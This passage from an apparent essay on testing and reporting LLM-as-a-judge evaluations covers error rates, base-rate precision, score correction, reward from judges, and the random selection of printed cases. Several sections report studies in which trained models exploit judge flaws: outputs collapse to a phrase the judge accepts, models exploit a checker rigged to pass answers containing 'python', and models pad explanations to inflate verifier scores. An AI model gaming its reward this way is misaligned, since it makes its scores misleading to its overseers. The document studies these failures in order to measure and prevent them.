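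A pass means little if the annotators barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that the test can't detect errors that the judge and the annotators share.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Annotators would still disagree sometimes even if they were all careful. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is. An agent that names the main venue but leaves out the second one, in Mexico City, may satisfy one user and not another. The same is true of an agent that books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy.

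The labeling guidelines settle such cases by the user's main intention. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table doesn't mind which site the agent used, unless the request indicates otherwise. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but other people could reasonably choose a stricter one. A judge that rejects the OpenTable booking has departed from a convention, which is a different kind of mistake from overlooking a screenshot. A case study that presents this rejection as an error should therefore also state the rule.

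Where people's values differ, a single label can hide the views of whole groups. In DICES-350, people of different ages, races, genders and education levels labelled chatbot conversations for safety. When Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the annotators together, four models passed the test, each with its best prompting method. When they tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed for Latinx annotators.

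Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter version for research on disagreement itself, in which a judge fails if it makes the labels too uniform. A simpler option for an ordinary accept-or-reject judge is to have several people mark each output, let them correct plain oversights, and keep a separate category for outputs on which they still disagree. If the judge's error rates are similar whether those outputs count as good or bad, the dispute doesn't matter much. If the rates differ a lot, the result depends heavily on the rule for labeling them.

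### Labels that a machine can check

For some tasks, software can check the output, so no one needs to give an opinion of it. A program can run code on test inputs, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. A persuasive critique from the judge can't change the result, and anyone can repeat the check.

People still decide what the machine checks. Suppose a sorting function wrongly deletes repeated numbers, but none of the test lists contains any. The function passes every test, and a judge that correctly rejects it appears to be wrong. A proof checker covers every case of the theorem, but if someone translated the original problem incorrectly, it can confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

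It is even harder to use a proof checker to mark a judge of ordinary written proofs. A valid formal version shows that the theorem is true, but whoever wrote it may have repaired a gap in the original. A written proof may also be right even if nobody manages to formalize it. A proof checker is most suitable when the judge reads a formal proof and has to predict whether the checker will accept it. Similarly, a judge of code can predict whether a program will pass unseen tests.

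For written solutions, automatic checking often covers only the final answer. Wang and colleagues had reference answers for all their problems but needed experts to decide whether the reasoning was sound. Even the final answers were hard to match automatically. Math-Verify, a rule-based program, agreed with the experts' answer labels on only 67.7% of the solutions, even though a language model had already extracted the final answers for it.

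Answer keys can contain mistakes too. Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve their problems a second time, then repaired or discarded any problem for which the answers differed. When they checked a smaller set again, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of those problems.

Machine-checked labels leave out most of the work that people want AI judges for, such as deciding whether a summary is fluent, a reply to a student is kind or a research report is useful. Where a reliable check exists, developers can often run it instead of using a judge. A machine can check only part of many other tasks. If a customer asks for a medium black jacket, but black is sold out and the shopping agent buys navy, the shop's database can show that the agent ordered a medium, but someone still has to decide whether the navy jacket was what the customer wanted.

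## Does a judge that tests well also work well in use?

With a random sample and sound labels, the clothing shop can estimate how often judge A accepts bad orders and rejects good ones. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on how the shop uses the verdicts. It might use them to raise alarms, to report how often its agent succeeds, or to train a better agent.

### Rare failures and false alarms

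Suppose 1% of the shop's orders are bad, and judge A flags 90% of the bad ones but also 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are right. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad orders, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be right.

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right. It equals cb / (cb + w(1 − b)), where b is the share of outputs that are bad, c is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches, and w is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Medical researchers use this formula for diagnostic tests, and it appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

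When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on w, the share of good orders the judge wrongly flags. If judge A caught every bad order, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it wrongly flagged 0.9% of good orders instead of 5%, its precision would rise to 50%.

A precision of 15% may be acceptable. An employee who checks all 585 flags finds 90 bad orders, and would have to check about 9,000 random orders to find as many. But a shop that automatically cancels every flagged order would cancel 495 good ones.

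### What MagicSchool changed

MagicSchool had a much worse version of this problem. It runs 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure. Rohlfs and colleagues ran them on 2,482 synthetic test cases, for about 52,000 verdicts. The judges raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 (0.6%) were right. Real failures were so rare that even if only 1% of the verdicts had been wrong flags, there would have been about 520 false alarms.

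The judges had similar trouble in the live product. A second AI judge re-examined about 140,000 failures that they had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. On one day, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the judge's model. Staff had to spend time working out that the product itself hadn't got worse.

The team made three changes. It had most of the judges examine each output up to five times, and sent a flag to the analysts' main queue only if every run agreed. If the runs were independent, requiring all three of three runs to flag an order would cut judge A's wrong flags from 5% of good orders to about 0.01%, but it would also cut the share of bad orders caught from 90% to 73%. Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

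The team also chose a model separately for each judge, and it softened most of the rubrics so that a response failed only for a clear and serious fault. For example, the old rubric for sycophancy flagged any response with three phrases of excessive praise close together, even if it also gave the student specific corrections. The new rubric doesn't flag a response for the number of phrases alone.

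After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same test cases, and 43 were right (49%).

Softening a judge to reduce false alarms can also make it miss real failures, so the team wrote 570 examples of serious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and had people confirm every one. Before the changes, the worst judge caught 73% of its examples. Afterwards, all 21 judges caught all of theirs. For the judge with 12 examples, a perfect score rules out only catch rates below about 74%, at 95% confidence.

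The team dropped borderline examples and kept only blatant ones. These are a good check that the judges still catch the worst failures, but they don't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss under the softer rubrics. I expect those misses to account for most of the harm from softening the rubrics.

The 49% figure also has limits. The team used the same test cases to choose the settings and to report the result. It checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand, and it didn't test the three changes separately. The two judges that look for truncated and malformed responses, which are fairly simple faults, produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. Only 13 of the 58 flags from the other 19 judges were correct, about 22%.

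### Correcting a reported score

The shop might instead use judge A to report how often its agent succeeds. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects.

Suppose judge A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it accepts 50% of the agent's orders. If every order were bad, it would accept 20% of them, and if every order were good, it would accept 90%. The observed 50% is 30 points above the bottom of this 70-point range, so the true success rate is 30/70, or about 43%. As a formula:

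true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Out of 1,000 orders, about 429 would then be good and 571 bad. The judge would accept 386 of the good ones and 114 of the bad ones, for a total of 500.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges and points out that the raw score can be too high or too low. With judge A's error rates, the raw score is too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time would get a raw score of 83%.

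The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the shop measured them on 100 good and 100 bad orders, the interval proposed by Lee and colleagues would run from about 34% to 51%. Calculated without the judge's errors, the interval would run from 47% to 53%, which excludes the best estimate of 43%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Despite this accuracy, if it called 5% of a large set similar, most of those matches would be false, and the corrected figure would be only about 2%. That figure would also be very uncertain, because the specificity is estimated from only three errors.

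The formula cannot be used when a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, such a judge is as likely to accept a bad output as a good one, so its verdicts carry no information about the true rate. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a very small number, which magnifies every error in the estimates.

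The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the labeled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, a comparison between them favored the wrong model with high confidence. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

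### The judge as a source of reward

The denominator of the correction formula is Youden's J, which also determines how much a model can learn from a judge's rewards. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, good attempts at a task get an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones get 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is J, which would be 1 for a perfect judge.

Gupta and Joshi show that only this difference matters, because training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which removes the reward that good and bad attempts have in common. (The usual method also divides by the group's standard deviation, which adds another factor.) At a J of 0 the model learns nothing useful from the judge's rewards, and below 0 it learns to favor bad attempts.

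This analysis assumes that errors are random, with a probability that depends only on whether an attempt is good or bad. Some models can tolerate many such errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30% of questions.

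Even a model that improves may not have learned from the judge. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test problems.

Errors that depend on something the agent can control are much more dangerous. If judge A accepts any order whose final message contains a certain phrase, and 1% of bad attempts contain it, this flaw adds about one percentage point to the false positive rate in a test. In training, bad attempts with the phrase receive the full reward, so the agent uses it more and more. The same judge's false positive rate could then approach 100%.

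A model trained with an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. With one LLM judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. When other researchers rigged a checker to accept any answer that contained "python", the model trained with it got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. A rigged phrase that the checker accepted only half the time didn't cause a similar drop, because the model didn't learn to exploit it.

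*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes the same mechanism. It adds that researchers rarely report both how well a verifier agrees with people and how much the robots trained with it improve.

### Do better test scores lead to better training?

The PRIME benchmark offers the strongest evidence that judges that test well also work well in use. Wang and colleagues, who built it, used several verifiers to train two Qwen3 models, then averaged each trained model's scores on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The accuracy column uses PRIME's stricter label, which also covers the reasoning.

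| Verifier | Accuracy on PRIME | Trained 8B model | Trained 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 65.9% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 41.7% | 47.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that, for the five language models, accuracy on PRIME accounts for 94% of the variation in the 8B results and 92% in the 14B results (R²). But with only five points, a close fit can occur by chance, and a standard 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 35% to nearly 100%. Adding Math-Verify, which they left out of this calculation, lowers the two figures to about 58% and 85%. Leaving it out is defensible because it works quite differently from the other five, but a developer choosing a verifier might want to compare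 both kinds.

A more controlled comparison kept GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and changed only the reward. Rewarding sound reasoning as well as the right answer raised the 8B model's average from 37.1% to 41.7% and the 14B model's from 43.2% to 47.1%. The verifier judged only 46% of PRIME's lucky guesses correctly, so a judge can evidently miss many errors and still improve training.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship between verifiers' test scores and training results in medicine, law and finance. They used F1 to measure how well each verifier agreed with three expensive reference models. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the verifier gave one of the best results, but training Qwen3 8B with itself as the verifier made it worse.

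Very low agreement was still a warning sign. The weakest verifier in that comparison had an F1 of 0.54, and the smallest model trained with it performed much worse after training than before. The reference models also graded the trained models, so any bias they share could affect both sides of the comparison. Plesner and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Ranking errors and padding

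*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action, citing the features that mattered, such as the user's role. The task had only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which features decided the outcome in each one.

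The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately flawed verifiers while the program recorded the true reward. They also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it couldn't penalise irrelevant ones, which gave it a selection error of 21%. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one example it cited eight features when three decided the case. By the end of training, the verifier gave the explanations an average score of 0.94 out of 1, but their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

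Other verifiers gave inaccurate scores but did little harm. One worked from an outdated policy and ended up scoring explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the models trained with it reached 0.84 and 0.88. It still ranked most explanations correctly, and training depends mainly on the ranking. Training with an LLM judge that had a 9% selection error also went well, reaching a final true score of 0.87, but this was a single run.

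This result conflicts with PRIME less than it seems to. Arunkumar and colleagues found that selection error predicted the outcome better than score accuracy did, whereas PRIME measures the accuracy of accept-or-reject verdicts. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the selection error between a good and a bad output is (1 − J)/2, so a J of 0.7 gives 15%. Selection error is therefore closely related to the two ordinary error rates.

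The choice of test outputs is probably more important. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test, so it could expose the weakness before the model learned to exploit it. PRIME, by contrast, consists of models' ordinary attempts at problems. One hand-picked padded explanation with a high score would have revealed the weakness, but not whether a model would find it in training.

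The measured damage from padding was above zero in all ten replication runs and clearly larger than its margin of error in seven. But it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also trained on 14 real policies, but the task was too easy to show any measurable damage. Their findings cover one kind of task and models of up to 4 billion parameters.

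### Training on faulty code tests

The model could use the padding trick on almost any question. Some verifiers instead have many small, unrelated gaps. Zhang (2026) studied such gaps in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. These tests aren't AI judges, but they too sometimes accept wrong programs.

Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 250 tasks, with five runs of each. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Before seeing any outcomes, Zhang fixed the main comparison and decided that a loss of less than 1.5 points on new tasks would count as small.

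After 400 training steps, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks than the model trained on the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, so they overstated the progress of the model trained on them, but they did not measurably harm its ability.

In total, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Zhang checked all of them and found that 47.6% were truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs came from the same tasks. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the stricter tests. This part of the study was exploratory, and the estimate was 69% before Zhang revised the rules for excluding faulty tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

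The untrained model already tended to write most of the wrong programs. Their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow during training, or in longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models. Right and wrong programs that passed earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the wrong ones. Exploits might still appear with a larger model or a longer run, and this study couldn't have detected a loss of a few tenths of a point.

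Zhang could also predict where the tests would go wrong. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Tasks with a higher share of such programs tended to be the ones where training later rewarded more faulty programs (rank correlation 0.80).

A check before training can't catch a trick that the model learns later. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For the shop, that would mean labeling a random sample of the new agent's orders as well as the old one's, even if judge A's average reward has risen steadily.

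## How should cases be chosen and reported?

Suppose researchers have tested judges A and B on 500 labelled orders from the clothing shop and want to print a few cases in their paper. With a little extra work, they can choose cases that give readers a fair picture of both judges.

### Drawing the cases

Researchers should write down their selection rule before they see any verdicts. One sentence can be enough if it gives the pool, its size and the selection method. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020), a review of 120 papers, found that many didn't clearly explain their sampling, but one gave all three in a sentence: "From the top 500 projects, we sampled 30 projects uniformly at random."

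When comparing two judges, it is better to draw cases separately from each combination of right and wrong verdicts, and to print the size of each group beside its cases. In the earlier example of 500 outputs, both judges were right on 360, only A on 40, only B on 60, and neither on 40. Eight cases drawn at random from the whole pool would include about six on which both were right, and about half the time they would include none on which both were wrong. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice to people who read the logs of AI agents, suggesting that they sample from every score category and oversample rare ones that matter.

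A program can draw the cases using a random seed, but authors can still hand-pick by trying several seeds. If each seed draws one case from a group of 20, authors who try 100 seeds have a 99% chance of drawing their favourite at least once. They should fix the seed in advance, or take it from a number they can't control, such as next week's lottery result.

After the draw, the researchers run both judges ten more times on each chosen case and report the results. They keep a case even if its verdict changes between runs, because replacing it would mean choosing cases by their verdicts again.

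### A specimen report

Suppose 400 of the 500 orders are good and 100 are bad. The researchers draw two cases from each outcome, one good order and one bad, so that readers see both kinds of error. Their report might begin like this:

> The pool is 500 orders drawn at random from the shop's November orders. Nobody used them to develop either judge. A program drew one good and one bad order from each outcome, with a seed fixed before either judge ran. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted the order in ten further runs.

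| Outcome | Order | Number in pool | Case drawn | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Good | 300 | Grey socks, as requested | 10 | 10 |
| Both right | Bad | 60 | Agent stopped at the login page | 0 | 0 |
| Only A right | Good | 20 | Belt bought with a discount code | 10 | 4 |
| Only A right | Bad | 20 | Two shirts instead of one | 1 | 8 |
| Only B right | Good | 50 | Scarf with gift wrapping, as requested | 0 | 10 |
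| Only B right | Bad | 10 | Coat sent to an old address | 6 | 0 |
| Both wrong | Good | 30 | Boots paid for with store credit | 1 | 2 |
| Both wrong | Bad | 10 | Dress in the wrong shade of blue | 10 | 10 |

The eight cases would follow in full.

Without the counts, each judge would seem to be right half the time, because each is right on four of the eight cases. The counts show that the socks represent 300 orders and the dress only 10. They also show that A accepts 20% of the bad orders and rejects 20% of the good ones, while B accepts 30% of the bad and rejects 12.5% of the good. B is more accurate overall, but a shop that mainly wants to catch bad orders might prefer A.

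The reruns show which differences between the judges are stable. B accepted the belt order in four of ten runs and A accepted the coat order in six, so neither case is a good example of a stable difference.

The jacket order is one of the 20 bad orders that only A got right, so it had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing. The researchers can still print it separately, labeled "chosen for illustration".

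### Error analysis

Eight cases are too few to show which kinds of mistake are common. For that, researchers need an error analysis, which van Miltenburg and colleagues define as identifying errors, sorting them into categories and reporting how often each category occurs. They found one in only 7% of the papers they audited. An error analysis is more systematic than a few anecdotes but doesn't measure an error rate. Their advice is for systems that generate text, but most of it also works for a judge's wrong verdicts.

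Evaluators can choose outputs at random, by type of input, or by score. Random sampling is the least biased, but picking difficult or low-scoring outputs can be more efficient. Whichever method they use, the sample should leave out anything the developers examined while building the system.

Researchers can take their error categories from theory, adapt an existing list, or group the errors they find. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend testing the categories in pilot studies and writing guidelines with examples, because some errors fit more than one category. For instance, a sports report might credit player A with two points when A scored one and player B scored two. Annotators could call this a wrong number or a wrong name. In the guidelines, researchers can give one category priority or ask annotators to count such cases separately.

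Van Miltenburg and colleagues also want categories to describe what is wrong with the output, not what caused it. For example, "the critique doesn't mention the screenshot that shows two shirts" is a good category for a judge's error because anyone can check it, whereas "the judge ignored the screenshot" is a guess about the cause.

Ideally, at least two non-authors annotate every error. They see the errors in random order and don't know which judge made each one. The paper reports how often each category of error occurred and how well the annotators agreed, and its authors share all the annotations and outputs.

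Evidence from medicine supports hiding from annotators which judge wrote each critique. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of clinical trials, concludes that they probably overestimate a treatment's benefits when outcome assessors know who received it. The effect seems to depend on how subjective the outcome is. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no difference when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes. But in the one study it cites on subjective yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessment made the odds ratio about 36% more favourable to the treatment. So blinding probably matters little when annotators count shirts in a basket, and more when they decide whether a critique is reasonable. Annotators may still recognise a judge by its writing style, so researchers should at least put all the critiques in the same format.

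A program or another model can sort errors faster than people, but someone has to check its work. When Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents were doing badly on cybersecurity tasks, they first searched the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed clear refusals that used other words, so they recommend also reviewing a sample of what the search didn't flag. Language models are more flexible, but *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long agent logs, warns that they give researchers many more choices, and so more ways to reach the result they hoped for.

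### Fifty wrong verdicts

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, examined the errors of an older judge, VisualPRM, before building a new one for visual mathematics. They drew 50 random instances from VisualProcessBench in which VisualPRM had misjudged steps, inspected them by hand and excluded steps with faulty labels, which left 57 errors.

| Kind of error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
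| Accepted a step that misdescribes the picture | 20 | 35% |
| Rejected a sound first step | 19 | 33% |
| Accepted a step that relies on a wrong fact or formula | 8 | 14% |
| Rejected a sound final step | 6 | 11% |
| Other | 4 | 7% |

The sample contains 28 steps that VisualPRM wrongly accepted and 25 that it wrongly rejected. This tells a reader far more than the "cylindrical hole" case that another paper used to criticise the same judge. In that case VisualPRM wrongly accepted a step, and a reader who saw only cases like it would think the judge was too lenient.

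The sample is small, so the percentages are rough. The 95% interval for misdescribed pictures is about 24% to 48%, and would be wider if several errors came from the same solution. Kuang and colleagues can't tell from these counts whether misdescribed pictures or rejected first steps are more common. They describe the sorting only as careful manual inspection and don't report how often annotators agreed.

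The counts also don't measure how often VisualPRM is wrong, because every step in the sample was an error. A judge that errs on 5% of steps and one that errs on 40% could both produce this table. To estimate how common one kind of error is, researchers have to multiply its share of errors by the overall error rate. If judge B is wrong on 16% of the shop's orders and 35% of its errors involve a missed screenshot, it makes that mistake on about 5.6% of orders.

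Kuang and colleagues designed their new judge to ask separate questions about the picture before it marks a step, which should reduce the most common kind of error. Its overall macro-F1 is 61.7, compared with 55.9 for VisualPRM, so it seems better. But they didn't sort the new judge's errors in the same way. They give one example, in which it correctly checks a sum of four sales figures. Readers therefore can't tell whether it misreads pictures less often or improved in some other way.

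Running the new judge on the old judge's 57 errors wouldn't settle this. In the specimen, A is wrong on 100 orders and B is right on 60 of them, so B "corrects" 60% of A's errors. But A corrects 40 of B's 80 errors, or 50%. A sample of one judge's errors makes almost any other judge look good. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a related problem in tests of AI judges on software engineering tasks. One judge of code summaries led on items that people disagreed about, but a human judge showed a similar-sized gap when items were selected by disagreement. A fair comparison would take a random sample of each judge's errors and report both error rates.

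### Releasing every verdict

If the researchers published only the two accuracies, 80% and 84%, readers would know only that the judges disagreed on somewhere between 20 and 180 of the 500 orders. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports a real case in which gains and losses cancelled out. Adding irrelevant context to test questions typically changed the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, but the average change on individual questions was typically 6.8 points.

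A file with every output, label and verdict lets readers draw their own cases and look up outputs that resemble their own work. *Reliability without Validity* promises a release of this kind, with about 541,000 judgments, including each judge's reasoning and raw reply. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared file format for results on individual items, so researchers don't have to invent one.

### What to ask when a paper gives no rule

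*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that users of AI judges should answer. None is about how authors chose the cases they print, but several are useful to a reader who wants to know. The following list includes questions based on these and adds some about the cases themselves.

- Had the person who chose the cases already seen the verdicts? If the paper doesn't say, assume so.
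- How many outputs, prompts, models and runs could the authors choose from? *LLJ Cards* asks for every version tried, and for the results of the tuning phase.
- On how many outputs was only the new judge right, and on how many was only the old one right?
- What are the false positive and false negative rates, and on what sample?
- Did the developers use the printed cases, or others like them, to improve the judge?
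- Who decided which verdicts were right? *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-4 to judge Arabic text and checked it by having GPT-4 summarise its own justifications. Its authors called these "reasonably consistent", but nobody compared the verdicts with human ones.
- Does the judge repeat its verdict? In another study from the same survey, GPT-4 ranked sets of responses five times, in a different order each time. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept their rank in all five.

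If a paper answers few of these questions, the quickest remedy is to ask its authors for the four counts in the specimen, which take a minute to produce from the labels and both judges' verdicts.

### Objections

Random cases can be dull, and some are too long to print. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that page limits discourage error analysis and want conferences to allow more space for it. Meanwhile, authors can describe each drawn case in one line, as in the specimen, and put the full version online. They shouldn't keep redrawing until they get a short case, unless the selection rule limited length from the start. A rule such as "at most ten screenshots" is legitimate, but then the cases represent only short trajectories, and the paper should say how many longer ones it excluded. If both judges are right about 300 ordinary good orders, readers should know that most of the pool looks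 like this, even if such cases are dull.

Authors who print a case to teach readers how a judge works have good reason to hand-pick it, and labelling it "chosen for illustration" fully resolves this objection. The label also helps with the dullness of random cases, since authors can put a clear example in the main text and the random ones in an appendix. But readers may still generalise from a labelled case, as people did from the welfare story, so the counts should appear beside it.

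The label doesn't solve the problem of private data. MagicSchool, for example, can't simply publish students' conversations. It could still publish the counts, which reveal very little about any student. It could also have an outsider with access to the logs draw the cases and write anonymised summaries. If the company published only cases from families who gave permission, it should report how many refused, because their conversations might differ from the rest. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests giving data only to verified researchers, or releasing it after a delay. It proposes these measures mainly to keep test questions out of training data and to respect licences, but restricted access would also suit private logs.

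The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't fully check a stated rule for choosing cases, as Hinns and colleagues found with Bob's loan explanations. A dated public plan and a random seed taken from a lottery make cheating harder, but authors could still run both judges in secret before writing the plan.

The label doesn't solve this problem either. It gives outsiders no rule to check, but only because authors who use it don't claim that their cases are representative. A stated rule is still worth having, because many authors who would hand-pick cases without saying so wouldn't lie by promising a random draw and then hand-picking.
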